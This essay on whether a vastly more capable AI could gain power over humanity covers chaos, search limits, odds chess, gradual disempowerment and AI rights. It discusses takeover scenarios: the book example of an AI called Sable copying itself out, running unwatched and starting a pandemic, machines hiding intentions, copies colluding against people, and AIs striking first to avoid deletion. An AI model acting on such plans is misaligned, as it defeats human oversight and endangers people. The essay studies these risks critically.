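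In weather forecasting, small errors grow faster than large ones, which limits how much better measurements can help. Errors about large systems such as storms double roughly every two days. If all errors grew at that rate, measuring the atmosphere a million times better would add about 40 days to the forecast, because it takes about twenty doublings to cancel a million-fold improvement. But an error about a single thundercloud can double in about an hour, and twenty doublings then take less than a day. This is why meteorologists think that no one can forecast the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead, however good their instruments. Forecasts are already useful for up to about ten days.

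A machine a million times larger wouldn't even get the million-fold better measurements automatically. It would need instruments throughout the atmosphere to take them, because computing power can't replace missing instruments.

This limit applies to machines of any size, but it restricts prediction more than control. A pilot can't predict every gust of wind but can still land safely by correcting the plane's course. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that Heninger's calculation describes a table with no player, so it doesn't show how well someone could play. A player can catch the ball on a flipper and start again from a known position. In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter suggests that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

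That answer is mostly right, but controlling something takes more than intelligence. The pilot also needs instruments, a control stick and permission to fly. Similarly, a machine that steered an economy by constant correction would need up-to-date information about it and the authority to act. Without them, the machine would have to rely on long-range predictions, which chaos limits the most.

Some human behaviour can also be predicted long in advance, so AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) rejects the claim that it is chaotic in every respect. A machine might be able to predict that a bank's customers will panic if they hear a certain rumour, even if it can't predict who will get to the bank first.

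### Searching through every possibility

Extra computing power also helps surprisingly little with problems that require trying every combination. With one yes-or-no choice there are two possibilities, with two choices there are four, and with n choices there are 2^n. Suppose a computer has just enough time to check every combination of n choices. A computer a million times faster can handle m more choices, where

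2^m = 1,000,000, so m = log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20.

Each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations a planner has to search, so making the computer a billion times faster adds about 30 decisions. A planner who could already search every combination of 50 decisions could now search every combination of about 80.

Encryption relies on this. A common type of secret key is a string of 128 binary digits, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine equal to a million brains does 10^21 operations a second. If it could test one key per operation, which is a very generous assumption, it would need about 11 billion years to try them all. A machine equal to a billion brains would need about 11 million years. The defender can cancel the larger machine's thousandfold advantage by adding ten binary digits to the key.

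A clever attacker would look for a flaw in the encryption, or trick an employee into giving the key away, rather than try every key. Chess programs also skip most of the possibilities. A chess position usually has about 35 legal moves. If a program examined all of them, running it a million times faster would let it look only about four moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Good programs play far better than this suggests because they have learned which moves to ignore.

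The search limit also applies to machines of any size, but only on problems that have no shortcut. Some problems have none, and Wolfram believes computationally irreducible processes are among them. For others, a better mind might find a new shortcut. On hard search problems, a machine would gain little from being just a faster version of us, but could gain a great deal from having better ideas.

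### Waiting for experiments

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that making a machine more intelligent helps little when something else it needs is in short supply. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

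*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive model based on the essay, lists Amodei's five limiting factors. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Some systems, including chaotic ones, are too complex to predict. People may refuse to cooperate, or the law may require their approval. The laws of physics forbid some things.

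Amodei was nonetheless optimistic. He thought powerful AI, which he described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could achieve in five to ten years what biologists would otherwise have achieved in fifty to a hundred. This would be an extraordinary change, but it is only a tenfold speedup.

The drug rentosertib illustrates the problem. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule to treat a disease that scars the lungs. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, finding the candidate took 18 months, and the first safety tests in people were complete 30 months after the search began. The next trial gave the drug to 54 patients and a placebo to 17.

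PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while the placebo group had lost 20.3 millilitres. That is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose, so the final trial will follow about 320 people for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026), which means no patient's results can be complete before September 2027.

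Insilico began looking for the target in about 2019, so finding and testing the drug will have taken at least eight years by the time the trial ends. If a giant machine had designed the same molecule in a second, it would have saved 18 months, but finding out what the drug does to a patient over a year would still have taken a year.

A better machine could speed up some of the testing. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that worked twice as well could take a quarter as many people. The machine could also propose hundreds of drugs for doctors to test at the same time. Governments can shorten the process too. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it that December after an emergency effort with few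 precedents, but testing still took about 11 months, over a hundred times as long as the design.

Slow experiments would therefore delay the machine but not stop it permanently. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get round most of Amodei's bottlenecks. That is fair, because the imagined machine would be better than any of us at finding ways round an obstacle. But a machine planning to seize power with a new technology might have to hide its intentions for years while it waited for results, which would give people time to notice them.

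### Starting without a queen

A machine trying to gain power would also start from a weak position. People own nearly all the land, factories, weapons and money, and machines own none. In the experiments where larger versions of AlphaZero beat smaller ones, both players started with the same number of pieces. Odds chess is a closer comparison, because the stronger player starts with fewer.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, regularly gives odds to human masters by removing some of its own pieces at the start. Players usually value a knight at 3 pawns, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. Between good human players, an extra knight is normally enough to win easily. These are some of Leela's results against grandmasters:

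| Opponent | Leela starts without | Speed of play | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awonder Liang | A knight | Mostly fast | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Fast | Lost the match 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | Fast | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A queen | Very fast | Drew the match |
| Joel Benjamin | A knight | Slow | Won the match |

In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman recalls that Nakamura, one of the best fast chess players in the world, was surprised to lose to the program Leela with an extra rook. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the organisers used another program to rate the humans' accuracy in games that Leela started without a rook. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually won back the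 material as its opponents made small errors.

In March 2026 the organisers went further and offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started each game without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela's net handicap was about six pawns, which is more than the value of a rook.

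Thinking time matters a great deal in these games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) separates Liang's results by time limit. He lost six and drew four of the ten games in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. In the other four games, which were slower, he won one and drew three. Benjamin, who was 60, had hours for each game and won his match, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as fairly close. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player more, because that player already has a winning position and only has to avoid mistakes.

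Superior skill can make up for a large disadvantage, especially when events move too fast for the other side to think. A machine that acted in milliseconds would leave people with little time to think, as in very fast chess, while a rule that big decisions must wait a week would give them more. But even unlimited skill can't win some positions. In chess, a player with only a king can't beat a king and queen, even if that player is a billion times cleverer, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

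In the real world, both sides would have options that chess doesn't allow. People could bring in armies, change the rules or switch the machine off. The machine could hide its actions, earn money to buy more resources, or persuade some of its opponents to change sides. The chess engine Leela can do none of these things, so its results show that a handicap of a given size may not be safe, but not how large a safe handicap would be.

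### Keeping power away from clever machines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the debate has focused on the wrong quantity. In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they propose separating intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans have a great deal of power, which they got mostly from tools, knowledge and institutions rather than from bigger brains. On this view, the important question about an intelligent machine is what people allow it to do.

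The guide to the essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, rewriting its own code wouldn't give a program the password to someone's bank account. The guide also argues that people can control AI systems without a scientific breakthrough and without first giving the systems the right values. Engineers could follow the ordinary security practice of giving each program only the permissions it needs. In the future the guide describes, machines do more of the work, and a growing share of human jobs consists of directing and checking them.

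Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that extra intelligence would be useful in most tasks. In slides for a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess, people can't compute fast enough. In writing, there may be little room for anyone to do much better. In medical research, people lack knowledge that someone has to collect. He concludes that most tasks aren't limited by computing speed in the way chess is.

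They apply this to two abilities a machine would need to gain power. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human forecasters are already near the irreducible error, which nobody can remove with the available data. In elections that really are 60–40 contests, even a perfect forecaster will back the loser about four times in ten.

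The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human brains evolved on the African savanna under no pressure to forecast as well as possible, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing the machine with a modern forecaster, not with early humans on the savanna. A modern forecaster has polls, statistics and computers, including AI, and gets better as these tools do.

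A weakness of this reply is that if people get credit for everything their machines do, no machine can ever outperform people with machines. The comparison makes sense only while the people are really in charge. A president who always follows a machine's advice, and can't tell the good advice from the bad, contributes little to the decision.

### Why the limits may not protect people

The machine's limits also apply to its opponents. People can't predict chaotic systems or break strong encryption by brute force either, and their experiments take just as long. In a conflict, a side only needs to foresee more than its opponent does.

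The invasion of Normandy in 1944 depended on a forecast that was only a little better than the enemy's. Storms were crossing the English Channel in early June, and German forecasters expected the bad weather to continue. The Allies had more weather reports from the Atlantic, and their forecasters predicted a short break on 6 June. Erwin Rommel, who commanded the German defence of the coast, had gone home for his wife's birthday. Neither side could predict the weather two weeks ahead, but an extra day or so of foresight was enough for the Allies to achieve surprise. They owed this advantage largely to better data, which they had because they already controlled more of the ocean.

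*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the same general argument, accepting that chaos limits a superintelligence but denying that this stops it from outsmarting people. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also accept that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they see no reason why the bottlenecks should lie close to the human level, since human intelligence took people to the Moon despite its many limits.

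Nothing in the mathematics of chaos or search protects people in particular, but neither argument shows that a cleverer machine would win. If the outcome depends mostly on luck or on who has more soldiers, a large advantage in intelligence may make little difference, as in noughts and crosses.

A commenter on *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* suggests that copies of an AI could coordinate as a large group, an advantage that clever people usually lack. Human projects need many people with different abilities, and power goes to whoever can get them to work together. Thousands of nearly identical copies with shared goals could plan and organise themselves, and might pursue those goals in ways that people would struggle to detect. This applies only if the copies share goals, which today's copies don't.

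The weakest part of the case for withholding power is that people have good reasons to hand it over. An AI agent that can read a company's files, write to its customers and spend its money is far more useful than one that can only give advice. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that having a person approve every action would usually either become a formality or lose out to a cheaper and less safe system. They propose forms of oversight that don't require checking each step. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes both that control alone would be enough and that people would be slow to adopt advanced AI.

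Institutions can be slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. But an army, bank or government that delays may have a faster rival. Once one bank lets a machine trade without human approval, the others lose money each time they stop to ask a person. A machine could then gain power without defeating anyone, and people could begin to lose influence gradually through decisions that seemed sensible to those making them.

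## What would become of people?

People who had handed over many such decisions might later want some of them back, and they have ways to make a powerful actor yield. A court can fine a company, staff can strike, customers can leave, reporters can expose what it does, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire. Most of these restraints work because the actor needs something from the people it might harm, or because others of similar strength are ready to punish it. The third condition for a new kind of actor is that such restraints fail. A machine might overcome them in open conflict, they might weaken gradually without one, or they might hold.

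### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that machines could put people in the position gorillas are in now. He calls this danger the gorilla problem. Gorillas and people share ancestors that lived roughly ten million years ago. The human line became much cleverer, and gorillas now survive only where people leave them room.

Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* explains why gorillas, elephants and tigers don't overwhelm people despite being far stronger. People have tools such as spears and tranquilliser guns, work together, and outwit the animals. A machine with better tools, more copies and more cunning would have the same advantages over us.

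The number of mountain gorillas has risen to more than a thousand since the 1980s because governments pay rangers to guard them and tourists pay to see them. The gorillas had no say in this. Even a good outcome for people could be similar, with people living comfortably because the machines prefer it.

The comparison with gorillas has two weaknesses. Gorillas didn't design people, test them or decide when to switch them on. The comparison is also about ability, and we can learn little about goals from it. People cleared the gorillas' forests because they wanted farmland and timber, and an equally clever animal that wanted neither might have left the forests alone. Making a machine a million times larger doesn't give it any particular goal. Engineers could train two networks of the same size, one to treat patients and the other to win wars, and that difference would matter more to people than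 making either network ten times larger.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book of that title, Yudkowsky and Soares claim both that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival and that it would be able to act on them. Their prediction of extinction needs both claims. Kraus (2025) sets out the reasoning and then disputes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

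Engineers make a neural network by letting a program adjust billions of numbers until the network does well in training, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can look at the finished numbers and tell what the network will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things. A chess program, for example, guards its queen because that helps it win, whether or not it feels anything. But training may produce different wants from the ones the trainers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but it also left their descendants craving ice cream. A machine trained to be helpful might similarly pursue something only loosely related to helping. Such a machine would have little reason to keep billions of people alive, because doing so is not the most efficient way to achieve most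 goals.

To support its claim about ability, the book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. The machine could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has discovered. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that reproduce themselves.

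Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check its progress, or tested its products on difficult cases. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, adds that current systems learn from human writing, and that when they have harmed people their motives have been easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps them coming back, which makes money. This is a good reply to the idea that a machine's goals must be alien. But most tyrants have also had goals that anyone could understand, so it is less reassuring about whether the machines would be safe.

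On ability, Kraus points out that Sable wins against careless opponents. Its developers ignore warning signs and guard it badly, and the biology laboratories are careless too. Cheap AI monitors could read everything such a system wrote. Billions of other capable AI agents might also exist by then, and some might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might make a deal with one another that excluded people. That reply depends on the claim about goals, because agents aligned even moderately well would have less reason to join such a deal.

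Kraus also objects that the book's world hardly changes as its machines improve. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus was right about the testing, since by 2026 the leading developers were testing their models for deception before release. But that doesn't show that the tests would catch a system far more capable than the people running them.

Collier thinks the largest gap in the book's argument is its claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves steadily, engineers can learn something from each generation about the next, but they can't learn from their mistakes if it jumps from harmless to unbeatable. The book barely mentions such a jump and doesn't defend it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that the argument doesn't need one. He has a point, because even with steady progress,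 some system will be the first that could win a conflict, and nobody can safely test how it behaves once it has that chance. But if that system closely resembles the last one that couldn't win, much of what engineers learned from the earlier one should still apply. The book therefore gives good reasons to think a superintelligence would be dangerous, but much weaker reasons to be certain of extinction.

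### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control to machines that never attack anyone and do exactly what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which is easy to overlook because it has always held, is that these systems can't run without people and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

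Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want money, and because the buyer has earned some by doing work that others want. If machines do the work, their owners get the money, and companies start to produce what those owners want or what the machines need. A company that requires human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Even before a job disappears, people have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to teach it, which makes the machines look even better by comparison.

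States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to let them be productive, and if it treats them badly enough, the army may refuse to defend it, as the leaders of the Moscow coup found. A government with taxes from AI companies and an automated security force would need neither its citizens' work nor their obedience. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Law could also become a weaker restraint if machines drafted and interpreted it in such complicated ways that nobody could use it without a machine's help.

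Their argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once machines also write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful one could keep spreading after it stopped being useful to people. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney went into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

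People might try to use one of these systems to correct another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve poverty, at least for a while, but citizens would then depend heavily on the goodwill of a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people grow richer but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the more extreme one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous in economic statistics.

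The evidence from rentier states is mixed. Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions and kept taxing its citizens. Pensioners are another awkward case. In rich countries most people over 65 have no job and couldn't hold an effective strike, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the officials who pay the pensions, and the police who would face angry pensioners, are people who expect to grow old themselves. That seems right, so votes can protect people whose work nobody needs as long as other people carry out the result.

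*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. People losing their jobs over ten or twenty years would still have votes and could still block roads, and AI depends on a small number of chip factories and on very large data centres that are hard to hide. They might stop the process, or start something like de Garis's war. A slow loss of influence gives people more time to react than a sudden attack would, but there is no obvious moment at which to act.

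### What would people earn?

How much bargaining power people kept would depend partly on what their work was worth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work, although some kinds take a great deal of computing power. The stock of computing power keeps growing. Machines and people can replace each other at a fixed rate, so the amount of any one kind of work is

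X = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the computing power assigned to it and α is the computing power needed to replace one person.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live performance, does not. Machines eventually take over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people and machines specialised instead, as trading countries do, the machines' output would grow every year while the people's stayed the same. The economy would run short of whatever the people made, and at some point it would become profitable to use machines for that too.

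In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output that one unit of computing power produces. A worker's wage therefore tends towards A multiplied by the computing power needed to replace that worker. If renting this much computing power costs $3 an hour, no hospital will pay a nurse more than $3 for an hour of the same work. The rent probably wouldn't stay at $3, though, because hospitals would bid for any chip that could do a nurse's job. Wages stay above zero because computing power is never free.

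The share of output that goes to labour is H / (Q + H). Suppose it takes one brain-equivalent to replace each of the world's eight billion people. Then H is 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and labour's share depends on the stock of computing power as follows:

| AI computing power | Brain-equivalents | Labour's share of output in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chip sales to the end of 2026 | 50 million | 99.4% |
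| One machine of a billion brains | 1 billion | 89% |
| As much as humanity | 8 billion | 50% |
| A thousand times as much as humanity | 8 trillion | 0.1% |

The first row doesn't describe today's economy, in which computers can't do all the work and the owners of land and buildings also take a share. More surprisingly, the second row shows that a machine the size of a billion brains would leave labour with most of the income. That result depends on the assumption that replacing a person takes a whole brain-equivalent. If better software could do it with a thousandth of that, the same machine would reduce labour's share to about 0.8%.

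Computing power a thousand times that of all human brains combined is a long way off. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 13 years, but running that much on current chips would take more than 2,000 times the world's present electricity supply. Even chips as efficient as the brain would need about 45 times the present supply.

Workers could earn a tiny share of output without being poor. If total wages stayed where they are now but made up 0.1% of output instead of about 60%, output would be about 600 times as large. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before the machines came. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. Competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so the move couldn't increase total output. The workers' wages outside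 the zone, which equal what they add to output there, must therefore be at least as high as the value of what they would make inside it.

The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If farmland and energy are scarce too, the people in the zone have to bid for them against the machines. Restrepo replies that people also own the land, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise. Higher income from land would help a farmer who owns land much more than it would help a tenant.

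The result also concerns total wages, and some workers could lose a great deal. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, people move gradually from one task to another and total wages rise. If missing software limits it instead, a job can disappear the day the program starts to work, and pay drops suddenly for the last task that a group of workers could still do better than machines.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already gain from partial automation and could lose when machines take over the rest of the work. In the past, wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The owners of AI companies might also become powerful enough to change the rules, so that workers are no longer paid what their work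 is worth.

Human income would rise enormously if people owned the computing power. If the stock in the last row of the table were divided equally, each person would have a thousand brain-equivalents, worth a thousand times a wage. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like oil under public land. Either policy needs a government still willing to carry it out, so the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe applies here too.

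Refusing to work would no longer be much of a threat. Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse. If machines had a thousand times humanity's combined brainpower, a strike by every human worker would reduce output by 0.1%.

### Abundance

The same model also provides a case for optimism. If machines can do research too, the long-run growth rate of output is

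g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β),

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β equal to 2 and computing power growing by 20% a year, output would grow by 30% a year. It would double about every two years and eight months, and be 600 times as large after about 24 years. Research at present depends on the number of people who can do it, and in the model it depends on the number of chips. The result isn't an unlimited explosion, because growth stays steady unless computing power itself explodes.

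Past growth has done people a lot of good. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty do. Average income has risen more than tenfold since then. Compressing another two centuries of progress in medicine, cheap energy and crops into a few decades might save hundreds of millions of lives, though clinical trials and other experiments would slow some of it down.

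Some things would stay scarce. Land beside the sea is limited, and most people can't have more status than their neighbours. Thompson and colleagues add that many people want fulfilling work as well as the things their pay buys. Sport suggests that some of this work would survive, because spectators pay to watch human runners even though machines are faster.

### Joining the machines

People might also keep up by enhancing their own minds. Kurzweil expects this, and de Garis's Cyborgs hope to do it. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers listed four possible futures for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, but thought that people who wanted to match the machines would probably have to give up their biological brains altogether.

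If someone connects a brain to a machine a million times its size, the brain does about a millionth of the thinking. The person could keep the final say, but would be in much the same position as the president who can't check the machine's advice. To understand the advice, the person would have to become a larger mind, as in Deutsch's remedy, and philosophers disagree about whether they would still be the same person afterward.

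People could share in the wealth without enhancing their own minds. In Restrepo's model, someone who added a thousand brain-equivalents to their mind would earn about as much as someone who owned the same chips and rented them out. The better reason for enhancement is to keep some understanding and control of what the machines are doing. But the first people to succeed would have a large advantage over everyone else, who would then need protection from them as well as from the machines.

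### Law and trade

Hanson thinks people could live safely beside far more capable machines without controlling the machines' goals. In *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he describes the most likely future as "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and every leading AI has rivals of similar ability. Competition and law would push the AIs to behave, as they now push companies.

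Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* begins with a class of students who were asked what robots they would like. They mostly chose short, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Hanson thought this was a mistake. People choosing a country to live in look for one where they can earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear robbery, not one with stupid neighbours. Once machines could do everything better, people would be more like retirees choosing a country. They would have few skills to sell, but could live off their property as long as the locals respected it.

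Machines might respect the laws that protect people because they would need the same laws themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson advises using the same institutions, or at least similar ones, to keep the peace among people, among machines and between the two. Assadi similarly argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs with their own property would be reluctant to undermine property rights.

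*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, by a sceptic whom Hanson partly persuaded, starts from the case against this. At first glance, a strong creature will take someone's property if

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the owner could produce with it.

Law can deter machines from robbing people. If a thousand machines of similar strength all depend on property rights, one that robs people may alarm the others, which could be robbed next, and they can punish it. A single giant machine has no equals that could punish it. Hanson's argument therefore requires many separate machines that don't agree to treat robbing people as an exception. A reader commenting on *Prefer Law to Values* similarly argues that such laws would have to prevent anyone from centralising power.

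Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that trade could keep the peace. AI systems are now property, so an owner may delete one whose goals are wrong, and a capable one has reason to strike first. They give each side these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

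Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each get a payoff of 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. A treaty wouldn't help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, in a deal small enough for a court to enforce. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could get by attacking.

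The calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 they assign to attacking. They also keep that 5,000 fixed. A machine a million times the size of a brain might get far more from the land and power stations it seized, and might produce for itself whatever it used to buy.

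Whether people would still have anything to sell depends on what the machine is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is better than people at everything. If it is short of chips, it should still hire people to look after its servers, because doing the maintenance itself would take computing time away from finding primes, and people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are competitors, and it does better to take the power supply and let them "starve in the dark". A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a brain-equivalent on current chips takes about 1,000. By that rough measure, people still need less energy to do the same work, but chips a little more than ten times as efficient would reverse this. Including heating, transport and farming would raise the figure for people.

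Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out. It only tells us who should do which job to produce the most. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do useful work, but for most of them it was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people have property and votes, so they needn't live on wages as long as somebody upholds those rights.

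Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. By 1999, about twice as many studies had linked trade between countries with peace as with conflict. But all this evidence concerns human beings, who have similar abilities and can usually hurt one another, so we can learn little from it about a party that could win with almost no losses.

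The stronger side has also sometimes given up the benefits of trade. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry and used it to find more victims. Foreigners stopped lending to Portuguese merchants because they might vanish into prison, and the whole country lost business. The Inquisition carried on because it was powerful and gained from the confiscations while others bore the losses.

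The colonisation of North America is closer to the case of the giant machine. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that Europeans didn't necessarily gain more from Native Americans' labour than from their land. He applies this to sunlight. The Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that the same share of a billionaire's fortune would be about $77. A superintelligence could easily spare that light, but would have no commercial reason to if it could take the light without trading and produce more with it than people could.

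Native Americans had some protection from law as well as trade. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The federal government removed most of the Cherokee anyway a few years later, and thousands died. The judges, the soldiers and the settlers all lived under the same law, but the people with the power to enforce the ruling wanted the land. In 2020 the same court held that much of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation under treaties from the 1830s, so law can outlast a long injustice if the weaker side is still there to use it.

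Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely or improve their own abilities, because a sudden gain in power could make attacking people worthwhile again, even with contracts in place. They would also limit AIs' privacy so that people could judge how strong the machines had become. Their proposal therefore relies on people keeping the machines from growing too far ahead. They judge these limits only by what would keep people safe, but accept that the welfare of AIs might one day matter too.

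## Would its interests outweigh ours?

If a machine could feel pleasure and pain, people would have to ask what they owed it. A mind a million times the size of a human brain might deserve far more than a person does, if the interests of larger minds count for more.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more utility, or well-being, from whatever it takes than its victims lose. He objected that utilitarians, who hold that people should produce the greatest total utility, would have to accept that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

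The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* suggests that there is a limit to how good a life can be. Few people would swap fifty guaranteed good years for an even chance of a hundred years or instant death, perhaps because fifty years are enough for the projects that matter most to them. The choice might only show that people dislike gambling with their lives. But if each extra year is worth less than the one before, a utility monster that lived a million years would benefit less than ten thousand times as much as a person who lived a hundred.

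Suffering is different, because it has no obvious upper limit. Chappell imagines an unkillable monster in constant agony. The resources that would spare a person a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Giving it all the spare resources then seems right, even though it is one individual against everyone else. So a single mind could in principle outweigh humanity, and the most convincing case is one of terrible suffering. This is a better reason to avoid building a giant machine that suffers than to hurry to build a happy one.

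### How a machine could get more from less

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers might one day build something like Nozick's utility monster. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a person does from the same resources.

The interests of digital minds might outweigh ours because the minds could run on little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also multiply quickly, since copying software takes much less time than raising a child. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year.

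Its pleasures might be more intense too, because engineers wouldn't have to copy the limits on ours. Boredom and habit dull human pleasures, and evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much.

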